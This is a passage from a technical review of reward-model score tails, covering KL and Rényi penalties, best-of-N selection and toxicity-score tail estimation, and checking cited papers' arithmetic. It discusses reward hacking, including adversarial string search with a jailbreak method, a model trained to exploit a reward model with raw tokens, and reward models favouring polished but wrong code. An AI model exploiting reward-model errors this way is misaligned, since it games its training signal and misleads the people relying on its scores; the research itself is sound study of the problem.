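Random samples can't show what happens in the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-reward texts directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find strings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The highest-scoring text it found had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama. That is about 10 nats per token, which makes the text nearly as improbable as a string of random tokens.

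They then considered a policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL is 0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats. They give the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but the correct result of that calculation is 0.019. Adding the two rewards does give 0.0257, so Llama's average reward was probably −0.3329 and the formula is missing a minus sign. The printed formula for the KL has a similar error. Either gain is tiny for a KL of 13.35 nats. With the same KL, a policy could produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would score at least 4.6 standard deviations above average if rewards are normal.

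The search therefore found nothing like the enormous, easily reached rewards in the first theorem. But it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and only for Starling. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that current reward models are light-tailed in practice, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from two models that are now old.

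### Newer reward models

The later evidence mostly agrees, at least for ordinary text. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took a small Llama model's partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, generated 5,000 completions of each, and scored the completions with Skywork-Reward-V2. In the two examples they plot, the bulk of the reward distribution is irregular but the upper tail is close to normal. With 5,000 completions, though, a plot gives little evidence about rewards rarer than one in a thousand.

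Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, seem at first to disagree. They calculated a Hill-type estimate for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and reported a range from light to heavy tails. But they first scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. In the terminology of extreme value theory, all such tails have a negative ξ, and the ones they call heaviest have the most negative. Their estimates therefore can't reveal a fat tail. (Bounded scores cause other problems for tail estimates as well.)

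These measurements describe text from a model that has not yet been trained against the reward, and training can change the tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a small model to attack a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 by feeding it raw tokens, which need not form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. The target reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This doesn't establish a power law, but it shows that a light-tailed sample from the base model may not describe the texts that training reaches.

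### A penalty that depends on the tail index

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence of order a,

1/(a − 1) · ln[average of (P(y)/Q(y))^a over texts y drawn from Q]

which approaches KL as a approaches 1. Higher orders charge much more for multiplying the probability of a rare text by a huge factor. In the Pareto table above, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million cuts the KL cost from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but it raises the Rényi cost of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4.

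They prove that a fixed Rényi budget caps the gain in reward if, for some positive K and θ,

Pr(|U| > t) ≤ 2e^(−(t/K)^θ)

The cap grows roughly like the budget to the power 1/θ. With θ below 1, this condition allows some tails heavier than exponential. But no power law or lognormal satisfies it for any θ, so the theorem excludes the two kinds of heavy tail that matter most in the other cases.

With a penalty of order a, Hölder's inequality caps the gain if the moment of order a/(a − 1) is finite. For a power law, this means that a must be greater than ν/(ν − 1). A penalty of order 2 therefore works if ν is above 2, but with ν = 1.5 the order has to be above 3. An estimate of ν would thus directly affect the choice of penalty. Overestimating ν would be the dangerous mistake, because someone who took 1.5 for 2.5 might choose order 2, which gives no protection against the recipe in the first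 theorem.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed rewards and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value. The stand-in score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Because the stand-in is also a reward model, the experiment can't detect errors that both reward models share.

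### What the tail of the reward says about the error

The measurements are all of the reward U, but the theorems about true value V depend on the error X. If X and V are independent, a light-tailed reward implies that the error has a light upper tail. V exceeds some level v at least half the time, so Pr(U > x) is at least half of Pr(X > x − v), and U can't have a much thinner upper tail than X. A heavy-tailed reward doesn't imply a heavy-tailed error, even under independence, because the heavy tail may come from V. The profits of a trading program are an example, and clipping them to thin the tail would teach the program to ignore its largest gains and losses.

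Without independence, a light-tailed reward proves very little about the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that two heavy tails can cancel in the sum, but call this unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a way it could easily happen. Suppose a reward model never scores above 10, and some answers are so harmful that their true value is −1,000 or −1,000,000. If the model gives one of these answers a 9, the error is enormous although the reward is ordinary. The error is the reward minus the true value (X = U − V), so its upper tail then mirrors the lower tail of the true value, and no sample of rewards can reveal it.

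In practice, too, the answers a reward model scores highest can be correct less often than average. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. They found this pattern in the top eighth of answers by score for six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. One of the six models was Starling-7B, apparently the model that had passed the 2024 tail test. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The spread of the scores in the tail did not help predict where a smaller search would have done better. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct scored 0.98.

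A more direct test is possible when answers are simply right or wrong. All wrong answers have the same true value, so any differences between their scores are error. Gui and colleagues therefore suggest plotting the upper tail of the scores of wrong answers only. The usual estimators of ξ also apply to those scores, but using them this way requires first identifying which answers are wrong.

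## Picking the best of N answers: which tail matters

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. A language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The language model needs no further training, so the winning score is the largest of N draws.

In the insurance model, fat tails limit the damage from picking the best of N answers, but in the theorems about KL penalties they cause it. Work from 2026 on questions with checkable answers shows how these seemingly conflicting results can both be right.

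### A contest between two maxima

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) sort the answers to a question into correct and incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring incorrect one, so for large N the result depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

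Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. With two answers, selection helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, which happens whenever μc is above μw. As the number of answers N grows, the standard deviations matter more than the means. The largest of N normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), so the group with the larger σ eventually supplies the highest score, even if its mean is lower. If the incorrect answers have the larger σ and the lower mean, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero.

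Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the exponent is 1/0.18, or 5.56, and N* is about 260.

The formula for N* is only a rough guide. Take σc = 1 and σw = 1.3, and let half of all answers be correct. Integrating over the two distributions shows that accuracy peaks at 71% at about N = 15. It is 64% at the formula's N* of 260, falls back to 50% at about 3,500, and is 14% at a million. The formula's value is too high for the best N and too low for the point where selection stops helping. Yano and colleagues say that N* marks a crossover and not the exact optimum, although they report that it matched the optimum well in their simulations. Part of the error comes from √(2 ln N), which overstates normal maxima. At N = 260, it places both maxima 3.33 standard deviations above the correct mean, but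 only one correct answer in 2,300 exceeds that level.

When the correct answers have the larger spread, accuracy tends to 100%, but slowly. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, where p is the share of correct answers, so it shrinks exponentially. With normal scores it shrinks only like N^(1 − r²), where r = σc/σw, apart from factors that change more slowly than any power. For r = 1.3, the power alone cuts failures by a factor of about 5 when N grows tenfold. (The paper's main text gives a slightly different exponent, 2(1 − r), because it replaces the normal maxima with their limiting distribution. Its appendix has the correct one.)

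### The red and green calculation again

This is the insurance model with new labels. Call the incorrect answers red and the correct ones green, and measure scores in standard deviations from the correct mean. A green score is then Z and a red score is −1 + 1.3Z, so Δ = −1 and γ = 0.3. The ratio that decided the winner in the insurance model becomes

R(w) = Pr(Z > (w + 1)/1.3) / Pr(Z > w)

It equals 1 when w = 1/0.3 = 3.33. Replacing w by √(2 ln N) gives N = exp(Δ²/(2γ²)), which is the turnover formula. Only the sign of Δ is new, because unethical strategies had an advantage from the start, whereas incorrect answers start at a disadvantage and overtake correct ones as N grows. When N is a million, the odds that the selected answer is incorrect are six times the odds for an answer picked at random.

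The comparison also works for fat tails. Yano and colleagues describe a "critical" phase in which accuracy settles somewhere between 0 and 1. For normal scores this requires two identical distributions, so they expect it to be very rare. But for fat tails with the same ν, it is the general case. Suppose a correct answer scores above x with probability of about a·x^(−ν), and an incorrect one with probability of about b·x^(−ν). Among N answers, about Npa·x^(−ν) correct ones and N(1 − p)b·x^(−ν) incorrect ones are above x. The powers of x cancel, and accuracy tends to

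pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If incorrect scores have the same distribution as correct ones but stretched by 1 + γ, then b/a = (1 + γ)^ν, the same limit as in the insurance model. For ν = 3, γ = 0.3 and p = 0.5, accuracy tends to 31% as N grows, whereas with normally distributed scores and the same stretch it would tend to zero. If the two groups have different tail indices, the top-scoring answer for large N almost always comes from the group with the fatter tail. Accuracy can therefore improve steadily with N even when the pooled scores have a fat tail, as long as that tail comes from the correct answers.

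### Three kinds of error

Gui and colleagues approach the same search through the error in the score. They start from the calibration curve Q(u), the average true value of answers that outscore a share u of all answers. The average true value of the winner is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weight N u^(N−1) moves towards u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of answers.

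Suppose the score is the true value plus an error that doesn't depend on it. A bad answer then needs a slightly larger error than a good one to reach the same score. As with the cut-off on rewards in the previous section, the result depends on how many times rarer that larger error is. As the score rises, this factor grows without limit for normal errors and tends to 1 for heavy-tailed ones. For Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it stays constant.

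The next table shows the resulting accuracy when half of the answers are correct and each answer has value 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

| Error | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1 million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 50% | 83% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 50% | 73% | 66% | 54% | 51% | 50% |

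With lognormal errors, the true value of the chosen answer also ends up at the average as N grows, so the dividing line here is between heavy-tailed errors and all others, as in the KL theorems. Mixing even a tiny share of fat-tailed errors into normal ones eventually has the same effect, but the smaller the share, the larger N must be before it appears.

For fat-tailed errors, ν largely determines where the peak occurs. When errors are large compared with the range of true values, the decline begins near the score where the error exceeds √ν times its scale. Gui and colleagues calculate the best N as 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Changing the scale of the errors mostly changes the height of the peak. An estimate of ν would be useful here, but only if it is the ν of the errors.

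They tested the classification in 162 synthetic settings, combining nine kinds of error, six correlations between score and true value, and three distributions of true value. Each setting used 20,000 sets of 512 answers. With uniformly distributed true values, accuracy declined for Student's t errors with ν of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 at all six correlations. It never clearly declined for normal or Laplace errors. For Student's t errors with ν = 30, accuracy was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall, so 512 answers are too few to distinguish these errors from normal ones.

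A better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where true values run from −1.73 to 1.73. The decline occurred in 24 of 54 settings when true values were uniform, but in only 17 when they were normal. Normal values have no upper limit, so very high scores can come from very high true values as well as from large errors.

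Gui and colleagues find that normal errors are safe, while Yano and colleagues find that normal scores can drive accuracy to zero. The two results are compatible because the first assumes that good and bad answers have equally noisy scores (σc = σw). If bad answers have noisier scores (σw > σc), incorrect answers eventually win as N grows, which is the exception described in the previous section. Gui and colleagues tested this case in six further settings, with normal errors that were widest for the worst answers. Performance declined by N = 512 in four of them, and in one of those four it ended below random selection.

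As N grows, V(N) can change direction more than once. Suppose that answers are wrong below the median score, right from the 50th to the 90th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.9th, and right above that. Accuracy is then 40% at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. This contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which states that under best-of-N any bounded true reward either moves in one direction only or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than the calibration curve does. Stopping at the first decline is therefore optimal only if that curve has a single peak.

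### One principle, two verdicts

The table of errors also applies to the insurance model. It covers two equally common kinds of option, one of which scores 1 point higher on average, and gives the chance that the winner is of the higher-scoring kind. Selection amplifies that difference when tails are thin, as in the normal row, but when both kinds have equally fat tails, as in the t row, the winner's kind is close to random. If the higher-scoring kind is correct answers, amplification helps the user and fat tails remove most of that benefit. If it is unethical strategies whose hidden penalty raises their apparent return, amplification is disastrous for the owner and fat tails offer protection.

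The principle holds best for a fixed shift and normal tails. The insurance model already had exceptions, such as the large limit of Υ when ν is large and one group's returns are stretched. Another exception arises when a shift and a stretch favour different groups, as in the example with N* = 260. As N grows, thin tails amplify first one group's advantage and then the other's.

A more basic difficulty is that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. If we replace Pareto scores by their logarithms, the tail becomes exponential, but every search still picks the same winner. Stretching one group by 20% becomes a shift of ln 1.2, or about 0.18. For ν = 4, the odds ratio is 1.2⁴ = 2.07 on the original scale and e^(4 ln 1.2) = 2.07 on the new one. So the tail index reflects the scale of measurement as much as the search. A fat tail is reassuring only if we also assume something about how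 the two groups differ on that scale. For an insurer, that assumption at least has a meaning, because money is a natural scale and a fine is an amount of money, but a reward model's score has no such scale.

### What real reward models do

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, using six reward models. They report average scores for 18 combinations of reward model and data set. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, both conditions for an eventual decline held 71% of the time.

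Yet average accuracy kept rising. For the smallest of the Skywork reward models, it went from 33% at N = 32 to 37% at N = 8,192. One reason is that the turnover point, N*, can be extremely large. The published means and variances put it at around 20 for one reward model on school mathematics, but above 10^30 for another on competition problems. The normal approximation is also doubtful, because very low scores for incorrect answers increase σw without making any incorrect answer more likely to be picked. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail.

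Gui and colleagues also found few failures. In the six already described, all in code, accuracy changed in different ways as N grew. With the reward model Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With four others, selection lowered accuracy from the start. The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of the function, but they less often included examples or checks.

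The result also depended on which language model had written the programs. When Eurus-7B ranked the programs, the top eighth of those written by Llama 3 8B were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, while the top eighth of those written by Claude 3 Haiku were correct 13 points less often. The data set covers four language models, all from 2024, and has only 32 answers per question, so it provides little evidence about current models or larger searches.

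In a second experiment, with 256 answers per mathematics problem, only one of 16 conditions showed a clear decline. In that condition, a reward model given the answers without the questions lost 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256. The decline was no longer statistically significant when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the unusual format of the original input may have been partly responsible.

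### What unlabelled scores cannot show

If we have scores for 10,000 answers but don't know which answers are correct, the top 100 could all be correct or all be wrong. The histogram, the Hill estimate and every other estimate of the tail would be the same either way, but best-of-N would succeed in the first case and fail in the second. More unlabelled scores wouldn't help. Any method that predicts success from scores alone therefore depends on an assumption about how the correct answers are distributed among the scores.

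Yano and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their stopping rule. As answers come in, the software fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other component has the larger variance, the software estimates N* and stops once it has that many answers, but never before 32. The incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases. Stopping early could do harm when they also had the smaller variance, which happened in only 1.4% of cases.

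The gains are modest. For the smallest Skywork model, on problems where accuracy declines, the rule raised accuracy at a planned N of 8,192 from 3.7% to 7.9%. Stopping at 32 answers would have given 15.8%. Over all problems, the rule barely reduced accuracy and used 28% fewer answers.

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, makes a less direct assumption. It models the gap between a scaled reward r and the maximum of 1 as

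Pr(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

It then estimates κ by applying the Hill formula to 1/(1 − r), using the top √N answers. In extreme value notation, ξ = −κ. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, although it means that many answers score close to the maximum, rather than a few scattered ones. With κ = 10, 63% of answers score within 1% of the maximum, and with κ = 0.1, one in 10^20 does.

The estimate controls how strongly the method favours high scores. For small κ, the method draws an answer with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), and for large κ with probability proportional to 1 + r/λ, where λ is a setting. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.5 under the first rule, and 1.8 times as likely under the second. For values of κ in between, the method blends the two rules. The halfway point is the median κ over all questions, so half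 of the questions fall closer to the second, more cautious rule, however good the reward model is.

This is a reasonable trade-off. If many answers score close to the maximum, aggressive selection can gain little reward, and it still exposes the user to the reward model's errors. In experiments with N up to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Hsu and colleagues found that ordinary best-of-N often declined and the cautious rule stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails usually matched or beat both. But κ doesn't measure whether the top answers are correct. Squaring every gap 1 − r doubles κ but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-N picks the same answer. The estimate is also noisy in small samples. With 50 answers, it uses only about seven, which gives a standard error of nearly 40% of κ.

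Gui and colleagues recommend tail calibration, which uses labels instead. For each question, it subtracts the share of correct answers among all 32 from the share among the top 4, then averages the differences over questions. This is the comparison needed in the insurance model, between the red share at the top and the red share in a random sample. Tail calibration uses only the ranks of the rewards, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

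Gui and colleagues tested their method by using half of the questions to decide whether and how much to limit N, and the other half to measure the result. Compared with always using N = 32, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with bad tails. A softer rule that picks high-ranked answers at random, with its strength also tuned on labelled data, did about as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as tail calibration at predicting where a limit would help (a score of 0.97 against 0.98), but it also requires labels and doesn't show which values of N are affected. Gui and colleagues could not compare their method with Best-of-Tails because their data lacked suitably scaled rewards.

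Labels measure accuracy only for the part of the ranking they cover. In the earlier example with normal scores, 72% of the top eighth of answers are correct, but the best of a million is correct only 14% of the time. To check a search with N = 1,000, someone has to label answers from roughly the top 0.1%. Labelling 200 of them would measure their accuracy with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Finding those 200 requires generating and scoring 200,000 answers.

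## Toxicity scores: three false findings about tails

Developers also score a language model's answers for harm, with higher scores for worse answers. Most safety tests report an average, which can hide rare but very bad answers. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) proposed ranking models by "tail value at risk", the average score over a fixed share of the worst outputs, such as the worst tenth. In their comparison, Flan-T5 came sixth by the usual win rate but close to last in the rankings based on tails.

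That statistic measures the size of a tail, but tails of the same size can have different shapes. Suppose the excesses over a threshold average 1 for two models, but the first model's tail is exponential and the second's is generalised Pareto with ξ = 0.2. One exceedance in 1,000 overshoots the threshold by more than 6.9 for the first model and 11.9 for the second. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou tested whether such differences show up in practice.

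Zhou used four open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Each model continued the same 30,000 unfinished texts from a benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which had found that even harmless openings can lead language models to write toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify then gave each continuation a probability of being toxic. Most scores were tiny, and Qwen's averaged about 0.003.

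### Five checks fixed in advance

Before the full runs, Zhou wrote down five checks that a pair of models had to pass before any difference in ξ would count.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average | The 95% interval for the difference in average score lies within ±0.10 |
| Tail size | The 95% interval for the difference in tail value at risk (worst tenth) lies within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 exceedances |
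| Fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject a generalised Pareto tail for either model at the 5% level |
| Stability | Moving the threshold by two percentiles in either direction changes ξ by less than 0.05 for both models |

The tolerances for the average and the tail size apply to scores on a logit scale, explained below, where a change of 0.10 is a relative change of about 10% in a small probability. Both checks are equivalence tests. An ordinary test may find no significant difference because there is too little data. *Equivalence Tests* explains that an equivalence test starts by assuming there is a difference large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule it out.

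The Anderson–Darling test measures the gap between the data and the fitted curve, with extra weight on the extremes.

A pair that passes all five checks counts as different in shape if the two 95% intervals for ξ don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. In simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from two samples of the same population overlapped 99.5% of the time, so requiring no overlap is like testing at the 0.5% level rather than the 5% level.

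### How many exceedances a comparison needs

The required sample size follows from the standard error of a generalised Pareto estimate, (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. This formula needs a ξ above −0.5. For two independent models with similar shapes and k exceedances each, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of

(1 + ξ) · √(2/k)

To be significant at the 5% level, the estimated difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for k gives

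k = 2 · 2.80² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model, ξ near 0 | Prompts per model, if the top 5% count as the tail | Exceedances per model, ξ near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 22,700 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 11,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 5,670 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 1,420 |

Zhou chose 30,000 prompts to detect a difference of 0.10 when the shape ξ is near zero. These prompts give 1,500 exceedances, slightly fewer than the 1,570 in the table. The last column applies the same formula to a shape of 0.9, roughly the value the first fits produced. At that shape, 1,500 exceedances can reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 or more.

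The rule for declaring a difference needs more data than the formula implies. Zhou simulated 80 pairs of generalised Pareto samples for each setting. With 1,500 exceedances, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of pairs. It detected a difference of exactly 0.10 in at most 46%, because about half of the estimated differences then fall below the 0.10 minimum. When the shapes were equal, it reported a difference in at most 4% of pairs.

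### A difference of 0.28 from 100 exceedances

Before the full runs, Zhou ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts to see whether disturbing a model changes the tail of its scores. The pilot added random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside Qwen. At each noise level, the top 5% of the scores gave 100 exceedances for estimating ξ. The estimates were 0.69 without noise, and 0.75, 0.97 and 0.90 as the noise increased. Moderate noise seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, nearly three times the minimum for a reportable effect.

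With 100 exceedances and these estimates, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, so the effect was only 1.1 standard errors. If two samples had the same true shape, a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time. The pilot's four noise levels also gave six pairs to choose from. Four independent estimates with a standard error of 0.19 each typically span about 0.38 from lowest to highest, so the four pilot estimates were closer together than they would usually be by chance alone.

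With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with moderate noise, a difference of 0.009. The estimate without noise changed by 0.22 between the pilot and the full run, almost as much as the supposed effect of the noise. The full run does not rule out a modest effect, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.07.

The Anderson–Darling test found no problem with the fit in any of the four pilot samples, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, measured how often this test rejects a generalised Pareto distribution at the 5% level when the data come from a different distribution.

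| True distribution of the excesses | 50 excesses | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 2 | 47% | 65% | 95% | 100% |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 13% | 28% | 69% | 98% |
| Half with ξ = 0, half with ξ = 0.4 | 7% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 0.25 | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

With 100 excesses, the test misses a lognormal almost three times out of four. It hardly ever detects the mixture, even with 400, because a single generalised Pareto curve can fit it closely. Such a curve can understate ξ and still pass the test, which is another reason to test each family in a strategy space separately.

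### Scores that cannot exceed 1

The full run gave estimates of the shape ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models. The true ξ can't be positive, because Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1. Yet under the test that Beale and colleagues proposed, these estimates would count as a very fat tail, with ν between about 0.8 and 1.1.

Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which removes the scale's upper limit, and the fat tails disappeared. The logit maps 0.003 to −5.8, 0.5 to 0 and 0.999 to 6.9.

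| Model | ξ from probabilities, top 5% | p-value of fit | ξ from logits, top 1% (95% interval) | p-value of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.907 | 0.080 | −0.004 (−0.134 to 0.110) | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.976 | 0.020 | −0.055 (−0.229 to 0.047) | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.934 | 0.004 | −0.099 (−0.217 to −0.013) | 0.83 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.210 | 0.002 | −0.179 (−0.273 to −0.088) | 0.25 |

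The fit check rejected three of the four impossible tails but passed Qwen's, even with 1,500 exceedances. Knowing that the scores have a limit is a better safeguard. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which fits tails to similarity scores from search systems, doesn't allow ξ to be positive.

The slightly negative values in the logit column don't show that logits have an upper limit. Belzile and Davison point out that a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, approaches its limiting shape of ξ = 0 so slowly that fits to normal data give negative shapes in practice. At the 99th percentile of a normal distribution, the local shape is about −0.13, which is close to these estimates.

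Zhou attributes the false fat tails to scores piling up just below 1, but this explains only part of what happened. A pile-up at a hard limit pushes ξ down, so it can't have caused the estimates of +0.9 to +1.2. When the density stays roughly level up to the limit, as in a uniform distribution, ξ is −1. Mistral Nemo's probabilities, 14% of which were above 0.9, gave an estimate of −1.01 when only the top 1% counted as the tail.

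Those estimates more likely come from the low end of the scale, where s is close to e raised to the power of its logit. If the logits have an exponential tail with an average excess of 1, the small probabilities follow a power law with ξ = 1. Suppose one score in 20 exceeds 0.0067 and the logits above that level have such a tail. A power law fitted to the probabilities would predict that one score in 10,000 exceeds 3.3, whereas the true level is 0.77. The power law describes small scores fairly well but fails at the high scores, where the toxic texts are.

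The logit scale has its own drawback, because it can hide differences in tail shape. Best-of-Tails assumes bounded tails, where the probability of a score within u of the limit is proportional to u^(1/κ) and ξ = −κ. Near the limit, the logit of a score s is approximately −ln(1 − s), so the probability that it exceeds a high level x is proportional to e^(−x/κ), which is an exponential tail with ξ = 0 for any κ. Two models with different shapes on the probability scale would therefore have the same limiting shape on the logit scale. They would differ instead in their average excess, which affects the tail size that the study matches. Part of the negative result may therefore be due to the transform.

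Tail estimates for other measurements also depend on the scale. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed wave heights in the North Sea. They estimated ξ at −0.12 for the height and +0.11 for its square, which is proportional to the force on an offshore platform. Neither 95% interval includes zero. The estimated height of the 100-year wave conditions was 14.7 metres when they analysed height and 16.3 metres when they analysed its square. An engineer can choose between height and force according to the purpose, but neither a toxicity score nor its logit measures harm. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as long in logits as the step from 0.5 to 0.91, but it may not reflect a meaningful difference between texts. Three continuations that Zhou prints (a fictional threat, a football fan's complaint and a quoted argument)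 all score between 0.995 and 0.998.

### One threshold out of five

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, taking the top 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of scores as the tail. With the top 3%, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B met the criteria for a real difference. They passed the first four checks, their estimates of ξ differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. Someone who had looked only at that threshold would have had a publishable result, but none of the other 29 comparisons met the criteria.

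Searching over thresholds makes false results more likely. Bader and colleagues ran tests at ten thresholds on data drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution. Without a correction for repeated tests, they rejected the true model at one or more thresholds at two to three times the nominal error rate. The stability check guards against such searches, and Zhou reports that the pair failed it.

The reported reasons are weaker than the verdict suggests. According to the text, Qwen's ξ changes by more than 0.05 when the tail is changed from the top 3% to either the top 5% or the top 1%. But the printed values are 0.008 for the top 3% and −0.004 for the top 1%, a change of only 0.012, so the rejection must depend on the top 5%. Zhou also notes that 0.008 was the only positive estimate for Qwen at any threshold, but using the median estimate, −0.003, would still leave a difference of 0.128, which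 is above the minimum.

With 900 exceedances per model, the difference of 0.139 is about three standard errors. It could still be due to chance, given that 30 comparisons were made, but it persisted at the other thresholds for which figures are available. With the top 1%, it was 0.095 in the same direction.

The stability check itself often fails when nothing is wrong. Suppose both models have exactly exponential tails. The top 1% is part of the top 3%, so the variances of the two estimates subtract, and the change in ξ between them has a standard deviation of

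√(1/300 − 1/900) = 0.047

A limit of 0.05 is barely more than one standard deviation. Across both neighbouring thresholds and both models, the check would reject such a pair about half the time, compared with less than 4% of the time at the planned threshold, the top 5%. A fixed tolerance therefore becomes much stricter as the threshold rises. A better check would compare each change in ξ with its own standard error. Belzile and Davison describe a method of this kind but found it fragile.

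### Three hundred exceedances

Zhou had planned to use probabilities and the top 5%, but the final comparison uses logits and the top 1%. The paper discloses the switch and justifies the new threshold on the grounds that it is the only one at which all four models pass the fit check, and that it also satisfies the stability check.

The top 1% of 30,000 scores is 300 exceedances, below the study's minimum of 500. The paper doesn't mention this conflict. By its formula, a difference must be at least about 0.23 to be reliably detected with 300 exceedances. The stability check also can't be applied as written, because it requires moving the threshold up two percentiles from the 99th, and there is no 101st percentile. The good fit is less reassuring because the test has the least power where the sample is smallest. All four models don't pass both the fit check and the sample-size check at any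 of the five thresholds, because at least one model fails the fit check at each of the four lower thresholds and every model fails the sample-size check at the top 1%.

The result would still have been negative under a stricter reading of the rules, but the data would have been too limited to rule out a real difference. Only one of the six pairs, again Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, had matching averages and tail sizes. Mistral Nemo differed from the other three models by a factor of more than two on both measures, and the two remaining pairs failed on tail size. For the matched pair, the difference of 0.095 fell just short of the 0.10 minimum, and the intervals overlapped. The standard error of that difference is about 0.08, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with one of 0.2. If the true difference were 0.139, samples of this size would produce non-overlapping intervals only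 about one time in six.

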